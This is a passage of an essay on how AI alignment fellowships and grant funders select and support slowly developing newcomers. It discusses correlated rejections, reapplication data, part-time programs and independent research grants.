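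Some of this agreement may be correct, because a person who would be bad at all four jobs should get four rejections. Bommasani and colleagues found no excess of universal rejections in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. But those researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every company to turn down.

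Alignment programs involve some of the same people, though they don't share a vendor. Abram Demski ranks applicants for a MATS stream and also mentored at AFFINE. Linda Linsefors took part in Refine, helped organise AI Safety Camp and mentored at AFFINE. Programs may also start to use similar language models for screening. MATS already has a language model read applications, and Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs several training programs, says a surge of interest has forced it to automate much of its screening. If the programs all use similar models with similar instructions, they could easily overlook the same people.

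MATS and PIBBSS would probably reject our mathematics graduate, who has three months of reading and no research, for much the same reason, so applying to both would help her only a little more than applying to one. Dovetail talks with its finalists for over an hour and Iliad selects on mathematical strength, so either would be a better second application.

SPAR, a part-time remote program run by Kairos, provides a little direct evidence because each mentor chooses separately. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, the acceptance rate was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. If typical applicants in these groups sent two, four and eight applications, and mentors decided independently, a 13% chance from two applications would become 24% from four and 43% from eight. The real rates rose more slowly, which suggests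 that mentors partly agree, or that people's later applications go to projects that suit them less. Trying more mentors still seems to help quite a lot, unless the people who send more applications are simply stronger.

### More routes need more mentors

Extra routes also let in more people who won't do valuable research. In the earlier invented example, a program screened 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 were capable, and passed 87 people, including about 9 of the capable ones. If two more programs independently screened the same applicants with the same accuracy, they would pass another 145 people, of whom about 6 would be capable. That's 1 in 24, compared with 1 in 10 for the first program. Mentoring all 145 for an hour and a half a week over ten weeks would take about 2,170 mentor hours, or roughly 350 for each capable person found.

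The programs might not have enough places for all the suitable candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, and using more rankings changes only which ten. Likewise, a new alignment program that recruits its mentors from existing ones may not increase the total number of places. Each slow developer it admits would then take a place from somebody else, though the program could still be worthwhile if it replaces some ordinary fellows with exceptional ones.

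Hedden and Raghavan also simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates. Employers who each made their own noisy estimate of every candidate hired better people than employers who all relied on one estimate. They did better still when they averaged their estimates and all used the average. Averaging worked well because the simulated errors were random, but pooling scores could lead real programs to reject people with unusual ideas. If one judge gives an economist with an unusual idea 9 out of 10 and two others give her 3, her average is 5 and she is rejected. With separate programs, the judge who gave her 9 can admit her.

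### Applying again

The simplest second entry point is the same program a few months later. In summer 2026, about a quarter of MATS's applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the two groups.

| | Returning applicants ranked by a stream | First-time applicants ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15.2% (86 of 567) | 6.2% (102 of 1,633) |
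| Reached stream review for empirical work | 25.9% (72 of 278) | 14.6% (75 of 513) |

Returning applicants therefore made up almost half of the applicants the streams ranked. At stream review, they were still nearly 1.8 times as likely as the others to make a ranked list, and the 95% confidence intervals (21% to 31% for returning applicants, 12% to 18% for the others) don't overlap. The two groups had almost the same average central score by then, 2.51 and 2.44, so the mentors apparently saw something in the returning applicants that the score didn't capture. MATS emphasises that the gap narrows at this stage and concludes that streams don't see the two groups very differently, which understates the remaining difference.

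Returning applicants may have improved. Someone who spends a year reading and writing about alignment should have better ideas to put in an application, as you'd expect of slow developers. But the gap could also appear without anyone improving, if people who narrowly missed are more likely to reapply. Suppose MATS rejects 100 people. Twenty narrowly missed and would each have a 30% chance next time, while the other 80 would each have a 4% chance. If all of the near misses reapply but only a quarter of the others do, 17% of the returning applicants will succeed, compared with 9% if everyone had reapplied.

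Practice with the application form is probably the least important explanation, at least at stream review. Streams ask their own questions, and summer 2026 was the first round with fully central screening, so returning applicants had practised on a somewhat different process. Some mentors may also have remembered applicants they had nearly accepted before.

If the returning applicants were mostly near misses, reapplying corrects bad luck for people who already looked good, but does little for slow developers who looked hopeless the first time. MATS can't tell whether most were near misses, because its form only recorded whether people had applied before. It recommends recording which round they applied to and how far they got. It could also remove the dates from a person's old and new applications and ask reviewers which is better, which would measure growth fairly directly.

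Whatever the explanation, MATS would have lost 86 people it wanted if they had given up after an earlier attempt. The other 481 returning applicants went unranked again, and nobody knows how many good candidates never came back. With three rounds a year, our graduate could apply four or five times during the eighteen months she needs. But she would have to cope with the rejections and find a job or a grant to support herself in between.

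### MATS's special routes

For summer 2026, MATS also let some empirical applicants reach the streams by other routes even if the central score would have stopped them.

| Route to stream review | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Neel Nanda, below the general score | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Top tenth on the coding test | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Recommended for a stream by the language model, excluding Nanda's | 118 | 13 (11%) |
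| All empirical applicants at stream review | 791 | 147 (19%) |

Nanda, the interpretability mentor who selects people separately, had 23 trainees in the general process. MATS reports that five of the nine who passed the central scoring were placed on a ranked list, as were eight of the 14 who failed it. The rates are almost identical, so the central score barely predicted which of his trainees a stream would want. But Nanda may have ranked most of them himself, so an independent test would need another mentor to assess them without knowing who had trained them.

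At stream review, mentors ranked 13 of the 118 people whom the language model recommended, or about one in nine, compared with about one in five applicants overall. Still, MATS would otherwise have screened those 13 out. If reading an application takes 20 minutes, finding each of them would have taken about three hours, which seems a decent return. The result isn't much evidence of a different kind of judgement, because the model was meant to predict what the streams wanted.

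MATS thinks the coding test clearly added value, because streams ranked five of the 14 people it brought in and none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced normally. The comparison isn't fair, because those lowest scorers averaged 0.06 on the central score, while the people from the coding test averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at that stage. It's odd that people with such good scores needed a special route.

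MATS found that in earlier cohorts the coding test predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings, so it could put more people on the ranked lists without adding any better researchers.

Getting onto a ranked list is weak evidence of talent for any of these applicants. It means that mentors in at least one stream judged them promising from an application, a test or an interview, before they had done any work there. Some ranked applicants didn't get an offer, because there weren't enough places. If mentors tend to overlook slow developers, adding a special route that ends with the same mentors won't fix that. MATS's figures for these routes also cover only empirical applicants. A theorist might well be good at spotting promising beginners, as Nanda may be, but MATS has no comparable figures for theory.

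### A month with nothing to hand in

AFFINE's seminar differs from the other programs mainly in requiring no paper, plan or poster at the end. From 28 April to 28 May 2026, 30 participants lived in a chateau in the Czech countryside and studied the fundamental difficulties of alignment. AFFINE argues that nobody can yet state the core problems properly, so a newcomer who has to produce something within months must accept an existing framing and work within it. The organisers think this pushes some people who could do foundational work towards easier and less important problems.

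At first the participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers told them bluntly that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on anything they could make much progress on in a month. Other programs that want fellows to take risks could be equally blunt, since a reassuring sentence on a website may not be enough for someone who has been graded all her life.

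AFFINE also used its mentors differently, because it thinks that there are too few good ones to give every newcomer a personal guide and that having a guide discourages the independence it wants. Its mentors gave talks, workshops and some individual advice, but participants mostly learned from each other. They used an app to list topics they were willing to explain, and others asked them for sessions. This could save mentors a lot of time. The risk is that beginners will confidently teach each other something wrong, such as a bad definition of trust, and nobody will notice unless a mentor happens to be there.

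A month later, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They gave it 8.6 for its effect on how they understood the alignment problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. Refine's participants also said they would highly recommend their program, but Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 against its aim. AFFINE hasn't published any measure of the research its participants have done since, and its organisers say they can't measure whether people learned to think more freely. Some participants never wanted to be researchers and planned to work on governance or public communication.

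The seminar did at least look for people other programs might reject. According to its funding proposal, AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), applicants didn't need to know anything about AI safety, but they had to be highly skilled technically, decent team players, and the sort of people who would care about saving the world if they thought extinction was likely. Richard Ngo, who later mentored at the seminar, objected that selecting for team players was a bad way to find amazing scientists and might rule out some of the most interesting candidates. He also cared more about clear thinking than technical skill. One of the organisers, plex, replied that they wanted to keep out only people who were recklessly disruptive or closed-minded, and hoped to keep "the weird genius with odd social norms."

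Our graduate might have had a good chance of getting in, since AFFINE was particularly interested in newcomers. But one month is too short to reveal a slow developer, even if she doesn't have to write a paper. In a comment on the proposal, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about seven years, wrote that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years. He thought much of what people learned in the month might go to waste without longer support.

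The organisers had hoped to keep about ten people for another eleven months, and didn't expect new research results even by the end of that year. A year-long trial for beginners with no demand for output would be rare. The organisers planned to choose the ten partly by how well people collaborated and helped others learn. This would probably select different people than a poster would, but it would also miss some who develop slowly. Someone who is still confused in week four has little to teach, and someone waiting for one insight might prefer to be left alone.

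Money was part of the difficulty. A private funder covered the seminar's budget of about $180,000, or $6,000 for each of the 30 participants. The full year would have cost up to $1.6 million. After the seminar, the organisers were still trying to set up a longer fellowship. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and is discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS.

### Part-time and remote routes

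Part-time programs are open to people who can't give up a job or a degree for ten weeks. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, each lasting three months and usually taking 5 to 20 hours a week. It didn't require research experience. AFFINE added an online version of its seminar after more people applied than it had expected. It suggested 5 to 10 hours a week for online participants, who could watch talks and join discussions but didn't get mentored projects.

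A SPAR project at 20 hours a week provides about 260 hours of research, compared with 400 in a full-time ten-week fellowship. But a researcher who develops slowly could do several in a row while someone else pays her salary. Three would give her nine months of regular feedback, longer than any full-time program offers a beginner without a review.

SPAR also draws on mentors outside the few dozen senior theorists. It looks for people with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and asks them for 2 to 10 hours a week. This adds mentor hours to the field instead of reallocating existing ones. A mentor two years ahead of our graduate could teach her a great deal, though he might be worse than a senior theorist at judging whether her third failed definition improved on her second.

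AI Safety Camp, which ran online from January to April 2026, lets project leads choose their own team members. Leads need some research experience, but the organisers are unusually flexible about topics and say they may accept proposals they don't yet consider a priority. Tristan Williams, who led a project in an earlier round, thought he probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, and said the camp had judged him largely on his idea. The economist who wants to study contracts between AI systems might do well there. But Chris Leong, who has been both a participant and a project lead, thought the camp should filter projects a bit more, because newcomers may not be able to judge which directions are worth pursuing.

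The best data on what happens to participants afterwards comes from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Arb Research looked up 101 people from three of the camp's earlier rounds and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, it found eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It didn't judge the quality of their work or check whether other programs had turned them down. The camp brings some people into the field, but we don't know whether it catches those whom other programs miss.

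Kairos looked for similar evidence about its own programs and found around 80 former participants in full-time AI safety jobs. It now thinks its most promising people start having an impact in about 5 to 9 months, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years, mostly because they feel more urgency about changing careers. The new estimate is only weak evidence that slow developers are rare, because it covers only people Kairos had already identified as the most promising, perhaps the top tenth at SPAR, and so would leave out most slow developers.

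The part-time routes may help most when people use them one after another. Our graduate could join a camp team, use that work to get a SPAR project, and then apply to MATS again with a reference and something to show. This would work less well for someone who needs a year of thinking before she has anything to show.

### Shared records

Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which programs can share information about participants and applicants who consent. Kairos hopes it will become the usual way to find people for jobs and programs, and perhaps the basis for a single application system. It could help unusual thinkers, because a mentor who admires the economist but can't supervise her could use it to recommend her to a program that can.

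It could also make the programs' mistakes less independent. In the earlier example, three programs each miss a slow developer 75% of the time. If the second and third can see that the first rejected her, and each simply follows that decision half the time, the chance that all three miss her rises from 42% to 57%.

Hedden and Raghavan found a similar effect in a simulation where people repeatedly chose between two options and always picked the one with the better record so far. If everybody shared one record, an unlucky start could permanently put them all off the better option. Groups with separate records were more likely to discover between them which option was better. Similarly, if programs share a database and the first few philosophers in it happen to do badly, every program might stop taking philosophers.

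Talent Commons could avoid much of this by showing each program an applicant's work and contact details straight away, but hiding other programs' decisions until it has made its own.

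## Can independent grants do the job without mentors?

An independent grant can support a newcomer even if no mentor has room for her. A funder pays her living costs, often for a year or more, and she works on her own question. Supporting our mathematics graduate for eighteen months at the $5,000 a month that MATS pays would cost $90,000. She wouldn't have to submit a research plan at week five or a poster at week ten, so she could spend half a year finding out that her first definition of trust is wrong.

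### Expert time

Experts still have to decide who gets the money, and the hours they spend per grant depend on how many applications the funder rejects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected Steven Byrnes in 2020 and later funded Refine, made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Its acceptance rate was 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding applications it rejected at first glance (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). In the next eleven months it made 141 grants, and the two rates fell to 19.3% and 23.7% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

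If an expert had spent two hours on every application that passed initial screening, each grant would have taken four expert hours in the first period and more than eight in the second, far below the 60 mentor hours of a forty-week trial. But if the fund had accepted only 6% of those applications, about the rate at which MATS makes offers, each grant would have taken 33 hours, and about half of the saving would be gone.

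Fund managers can save time by relying on references. In 2022–23 the fund agreed to pay half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years, $100,000 in all, for her mathematical work on learning and alignment. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, had read relatively little of the theory and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him in a straightforward way. He relied on positive references and on comments she had made in other discussions. That worked because other people had already spent time judging her, which nobody has done for our graduate.

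Funders have one advantage over mentors, in that they can support someone they don't want to work with. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the directions Alex Turner had chosen for most of his alignment career, yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best of recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than he had expected. A mentor with the same opinion of Turner's directions would probably have given the place to somebody else. The economist who wants to study contracts between AI systems needs a judge who, like Habryka, will support a researcher despite disagreeing with their directions.

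### The logic of tolerating failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, explains why a funder might tolerate early failure. In his model, a worker can do one of three things in each of two periods: shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is better than the familiar one.

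Suppose a theorist can extend known theorems with an 80% chance of success each year. She could instead try a new framework that has a 70% chance of being right, and that will succeed every year if it is right and never if it is wrong. Over two years, she can expect 1.6 successes from extending theorems. If she starts with the framework and returns to theorems if it fails, she can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.64. The framework is therefore worth trying first, even though extending theorems is more likely to succeed in the first year.

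Two changes to the example reverse that answer.

| | Theorems in both years | Framework first |
|---|---|---|
| Two years guaranteed, and she learns whether year one worked | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Funding stops after a failed first year | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Two years guaranteed, but she can't tell whether year one worked | 1.60 | 1.50 |

If a researcher would lose her funding after a bad year, theorems are the sensible choice. More time favors the framework, which needs a 67% chance of being right to be worth trying if she has two years, but only 29% if she has ten.

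Manso's best contract therefore gives little reward for early success, because early success is more likely to come from the familiar method, and a large reward for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder has to commit to this in advance, since a theorist who expects it to change its mind after a bad year will choose theorems anyway. The threat of losing funding discourages exploration, but it also discourages shirking, so Manso finds that a funder who wants exploration may do better with more dismissals or fewer, depending on which effect is stronger.

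The last row of the table is a problem for independent grants. Manso finds that timely feedback is essential for exploration, because the worker needs it to know when to give up on the new method. Nora Ammann pointed out that a conceptual theorist working alone often can't tell whether she's making progress. In that case, two guaranteed years aren't enough to make the risk worthwhile.

### Howard Hughes investigators

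*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested these ideas on American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research institute, funds people rather than projects. It appoints them for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, has shorter review cycles, expects results specified in advance, and is unforgiving of failure when grants come up for renewal.

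Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records were most similar to the investigators'. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that a constant difference in ability between the groups wouldn't affect the result.

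Based on the comparison, the investigators published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. Their research topics changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of work.

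So both successes and failures rose, as you'd expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. But they also published 39% more papers overall, so even with 35% more flops, the share of flops stayed about the same, while the share of big hits rose by roughly two-fifths. These figures exclude projects dropped without publishing, so the real number of failures was probably higher.

This is good evidence for long, tolerant funding, though it's hard to tell which part of the package produced the results. The institute also gave its investigators generous budgets and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, which an independent theorist wouldn't get. Its selectors may also have recognized people whose careers were about to take off from signs that don't appear in a publication record.

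The bigger difference is that these scientists, unlike newcomers to alignment, had already proved themselves. Suppose a capable researcher who takes risks has a 50% chance of producing nothing in the first year, and someone who isn't capable has a 95% chance. If a funder was 90% sure that a scientist was capable, a year without results should lower that to about 83%, so it makes sense to keep paying. If the funder thought a beginner had a 10% chance of being capable, the same year should lower that to under 6%. The funder in Manso's model is unsure only about the method, but a funder backing a beginner is also unsure about the person, and so has a much better reason to stop.

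### The Long-Term Future Fund's bets

The Long-Term Future Fund's most tolerant grants also went to people with a track record. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report from the organisation that ran the fund, explains a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth to test his natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will tend to form much the same concepts as people. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, one of the six, wrote that he would have supported it even if he hadn't found the project exciting, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure". The Howard Hughes appointments are based on similar thinking.

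Adam Shimi, who went on to run Refine, got $60,000 for a year of independent research. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, said he sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it's hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception partly because Shimi had a doctorate and was looking for a job at an organisation, and partly because Hubinger was mentoring him informally for about an hour a week. That is about 50 mentor hours over the year, nearly as many as in the forty-week trial. So the grant paid for Shimi's time but relied on a volunteer for feedback.

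The fund did sometimes back unknown applicants. Marc-Everin Carauleanu had little record in AI safety when he applied to write about how altruism evolved in humans. Hubinger thought the choice of topic showed good research taste, and talked to him before recommending the grant. Hubinger noted that the grant's small size, $2,491, lowered the bar a little.

In 2022 the fund also paid people to learn. Gergely Szucs got $70,000 for six months to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing to it, and an anonymous person got $110,000 for a year of study. These grants come closest to what our graduate needs. The following year, a fund manager said that quick internal checks suggested such grants were often useful, but he gave no figures and said the fund had been making them in large numbers for only a few years.

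The main outside evaluation covers an earlier period. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up 23 grants, worth about $804,000, at least two years after the fund made them. Six had gone better than expected, five as expected, and six worse or much worse. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

Sempere could judge only 17 of the 23 grants, and eleven of those did at least as well as expected. He puts the success rate lower, at 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that was deliberately taking risks. The evaluation rests on one person's brief online searches and covers projects as varied as YouTube videos on alignment and a community centre in Moscow, so it can't show how often grants for conceptual research succeed.

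Sempere's difficulty with the last six grants is relevant to researchers who develop slowly, though. At first he assumed that grantees he couldn't find online had produced nothing. When he followed up, he found that some had work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. A funder that judged its grants by such searches would count some promising but unfinished theoretical work as a failure.

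He also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. He suggested that people first do the work for free, then get paid once they've shown they can do it, but he acknowledged that this has tradeoffs. Someone who can't afford to work for free will drop out before any funder hears of her, and people who develop slowly have to work for free the longest.

### Working alone

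Tegan McCaslin studied how intelligence evolved in animals in order to learn about the future of AI. In 2021, she got her third grant from the fund, for $80,401. Daniel Eth, the manager who recommended it, liked her earlier work but doubted that working independently was best for her. In the same EA Funds report, he described three ways long-term independent research can go wrong.

The most serious risk is that a researcher drifts away from what the field needs and produces work of almost no value. Our graduate might spend a year refining a definition of trust that applies only to agents with unlimited memory, when a mentor could have told her in week three that no real AI system fits it. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, so they may repeat mistakes for longer. And good work may go unread because the author has no colleagues to pass it on. Eth thought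 McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved.

Eth suggested that independent researchers share more of their unfinished work. This costs a funder nothing and can bring feedback from people who would never sign up as mentors. But readers choose what to comment on, and a busy theorist is very unlikely to pick a confused forty-page draft by an unknown beginner. Sharing drafts probably helps most once a researcher can write clearly about her ideas.

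Thomas Larsen, another of the fund's managers, thought working at an organisation is generally more productive than working alone. When he recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom's independent research on the inner workings of AI models, he also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations. Those jobs are very competitive, and Larsen saw the grant as a good alternative if Bloom didn't get one.

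A funder can also buy feedback from outside the field by paying for a doctorate. In 2021 the fund committed $250,000 to Amon Elders's PhD on AI safety, which came with several years of supervision from an established machine learning professor. This supervision takes no time from the few dozen people who can mentor conceptual alignment research. However, students tend to work on what their supervisors know, and Gleave thought research directions could be surprisingly hard to change afterwards. He estimated about a 25% chance that another PhD student he was funding would not move to more relevant work within three years. The supervisor would also have to see some value in a question like when one learning process should trust another.

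### Who pays individuals now

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers wanted to do other work. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* adds that some of the grants its author was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated for the charity that hosted the fund, and that over time this affected which grants he would consider. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

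EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and lets individuals apply at any time. The new fund openly accepts that most of its grants will return little or nothing. But in its launch announcement, EA Funds argues that there are already plenty of schemes for developing people and that the shortage is of new organisations. The fund started with about $1 million, enough to support eleven people like our graduate for eighteen months, but it clearly doesn't intend to spend all its money that way.

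The new fund also has a full-time head, whereas the old one relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Full-time staff should be able to answer applicants faster. But according to the closing announcement, full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply and struggle to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook. If that's right, the change could hurt unusual theorists, who need a grantmaker confident enough to back an idea that nobody else likes.

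Part of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that accepts applications from individuals and plans a funding round about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. One enthusiastic evaluator could therefore get the economist funded if a donor followed him, even if all the others ranked her last. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the first round should distribute about $20 million, and evaluators earn 2% of what they recommend. If that rate applies to every recommendation, an evaluator earns $1,800 for recommending our graduate's $90,000 grant and $20,000 for recommending a $1 million organisation, even though a stranger's theory of trust might well take longer to assess.

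Other funders also struggle to evaluate applicants. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gives grants to academics and independent researchers, but its *Grantmaking* page says that experts must nominate them because FAR.AI has so little capacity to evaluate them. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants program for projects of all kinds. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the program funded 42 of 654 applications, and that the organiser turned down some great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. People with unfamiliar ideas and no references are presumably the hardest to evaluate, so they are likely to miss out on funding most often.

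Much larger sums are available for *projects*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up the Alignment Project, which has £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million of that and said it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches outside the leading AI companies. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that the organisers shortlisted 101 proposals on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then had expert reviewers and a board choose 60.

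One of the 60 projects uses the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control advanced AI, which is close to what our economist wants to do. But its leaders include senior professors at Yale and MIT. The Alignment Project can support conceptual research from outside the field's usual circles if the applicant can already describe the project, defend its feasibility and budget for it. Our graduate would need most of her eighteen months to get that far.

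### Three people for two years

In a LessWrong post called *Alignment Fellowship*, a donor considered a much less demanding program that would fund about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit, much as the Thiel Fellowship gives young people $200,000 to pursue their own projects. The donor reasoned that researchers become less productive and distort their work when they must keep making it easy for funders to understand and evaluate. Such grants would remove the pressure that short programs create to choose safe projects.

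Choosing the three people was the hard part. The donor suggested letting every member of the Alignment Forum vote, or pass their vote to someone they trust, and funding those with the most support. Several commenters objected that this would become a popularity contest, in which candidates would campaign instead of filling in applications and people who wanted the money would post on the forum to get noticed. One commenter added that the method assumes forum members are good at judging who will do good research, which is a different skill from doing it. Researchers who develop slowly would do especially badly in this vote, because few members would have heard of them.

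Another commenter wanted to use the judgement of a few respected researchers while taking up very little of their time. People would bet on which proposals someone like Wentworth would find most promising, and the donor would fund the favourites unless he vetoed them. Someone replied that this would fund simulations of those researchers, and that if they had blind spots, anyone who tried to explore them would do badly in the market. That's a serious problem for the fellowship, which is partly meant for people those judges would miss.

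Two other suggestions aimed to include more people. In one, researchers would rate each other's taste, and ratings from highly rated researchers would count for more. A newcomer who had impressed a single well-known researcher could score quite well. In the other, about ten independent-minded people would each secretly nominate one candidate per place, and the donor would make the final choice. The donor liked the secrecy but admitted being unable to give the finalists more than a "vibe-check".

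With three places and ten nominators, there could be 30 nominees, and the donor would have to turn down 27 of them with no real basis for choosing. The donor could avoid this by letting each nominator fill one place without anyone's approval. Three fellowships at $200,000 each would cost $600,000, which would also pay for ten people at $30,000 a year for two years. An idea that nine nominators disliked could still get two years of support from the tenth. This would help the economist, who has probably impressed somebody, but our graduate would still need to meet one of the ten nominators.

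### More people on less money

Several commenters preferred smaller grants for more people. One thought $75,000 a year would give most of the benefit, and that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would be a huge relief to many people. The same commenter had once found a mathematics PhD and paid $12,000 for them to study for a year. That person later discovered glitch tokens, odd strings of text that make language models misbehave, and the research was for a while among the most popular on the Alignment Forum. This is a single success that the donor remembered, and the discovery was experimental rather than conceptual, but the cost was very low.

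Gleave's estimates suggest why small stipends might add a lot of productive time. He guessed that a PhD student who already had about $21,000 a year would do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week with another $20,000. The first $20,000 or so can add far more hours if it lets someone leave a full-time job.

Suppose $600,000 can support either three people at $100,000 a year or twelve at $25,000 a year, in both cases for two years. Suppose also that the three most promising candidates each have a 15% chance of doing important work and the next nine each have an 8% chance. Funding three people would produce 0.45 successes on average, and funding twelve would produce 1.17. Funding twelve is better unless living on the smaller stipend cuts each person's chances by more than about 60%. The case for funding twelve is even stronger if the selectors can't reliably tell the top three from the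 next nine.

Gleave would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work than eleven who each produce one, because a bigger field spends more time on communication and its reputation depends partly on its average member. These reasons could decide a close comparison, but they don't outweigh a difference as large as the one in this example.

Small stipends would also limit who could accept. The commenter who proposed them saw this as a useful filter, since people willing to live cheaply to do the research probably care about it. But a $25,000 stipend also filters out people with children, debts or a home in an expensive city, which have little to do with how well someone thinks. A funder could avoid some of this by asking each person how much they need, as another commenter suggested.

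Giving each of twelve people just one hour a month of serious criticism from an experienced theorist would take 288 mentor hours over two years, compared with 72 for three people. With 288 hours, a program could give 19 newcomers a ten-week trial with an hour and a half of mentoring each per week. A funder who wants to support many slow developers cheaply therefore still has to persuade theorists to give up that time, or accept that some of the twelve will spend two years on a mistake that a theorist would have caught in an hour's conversation.
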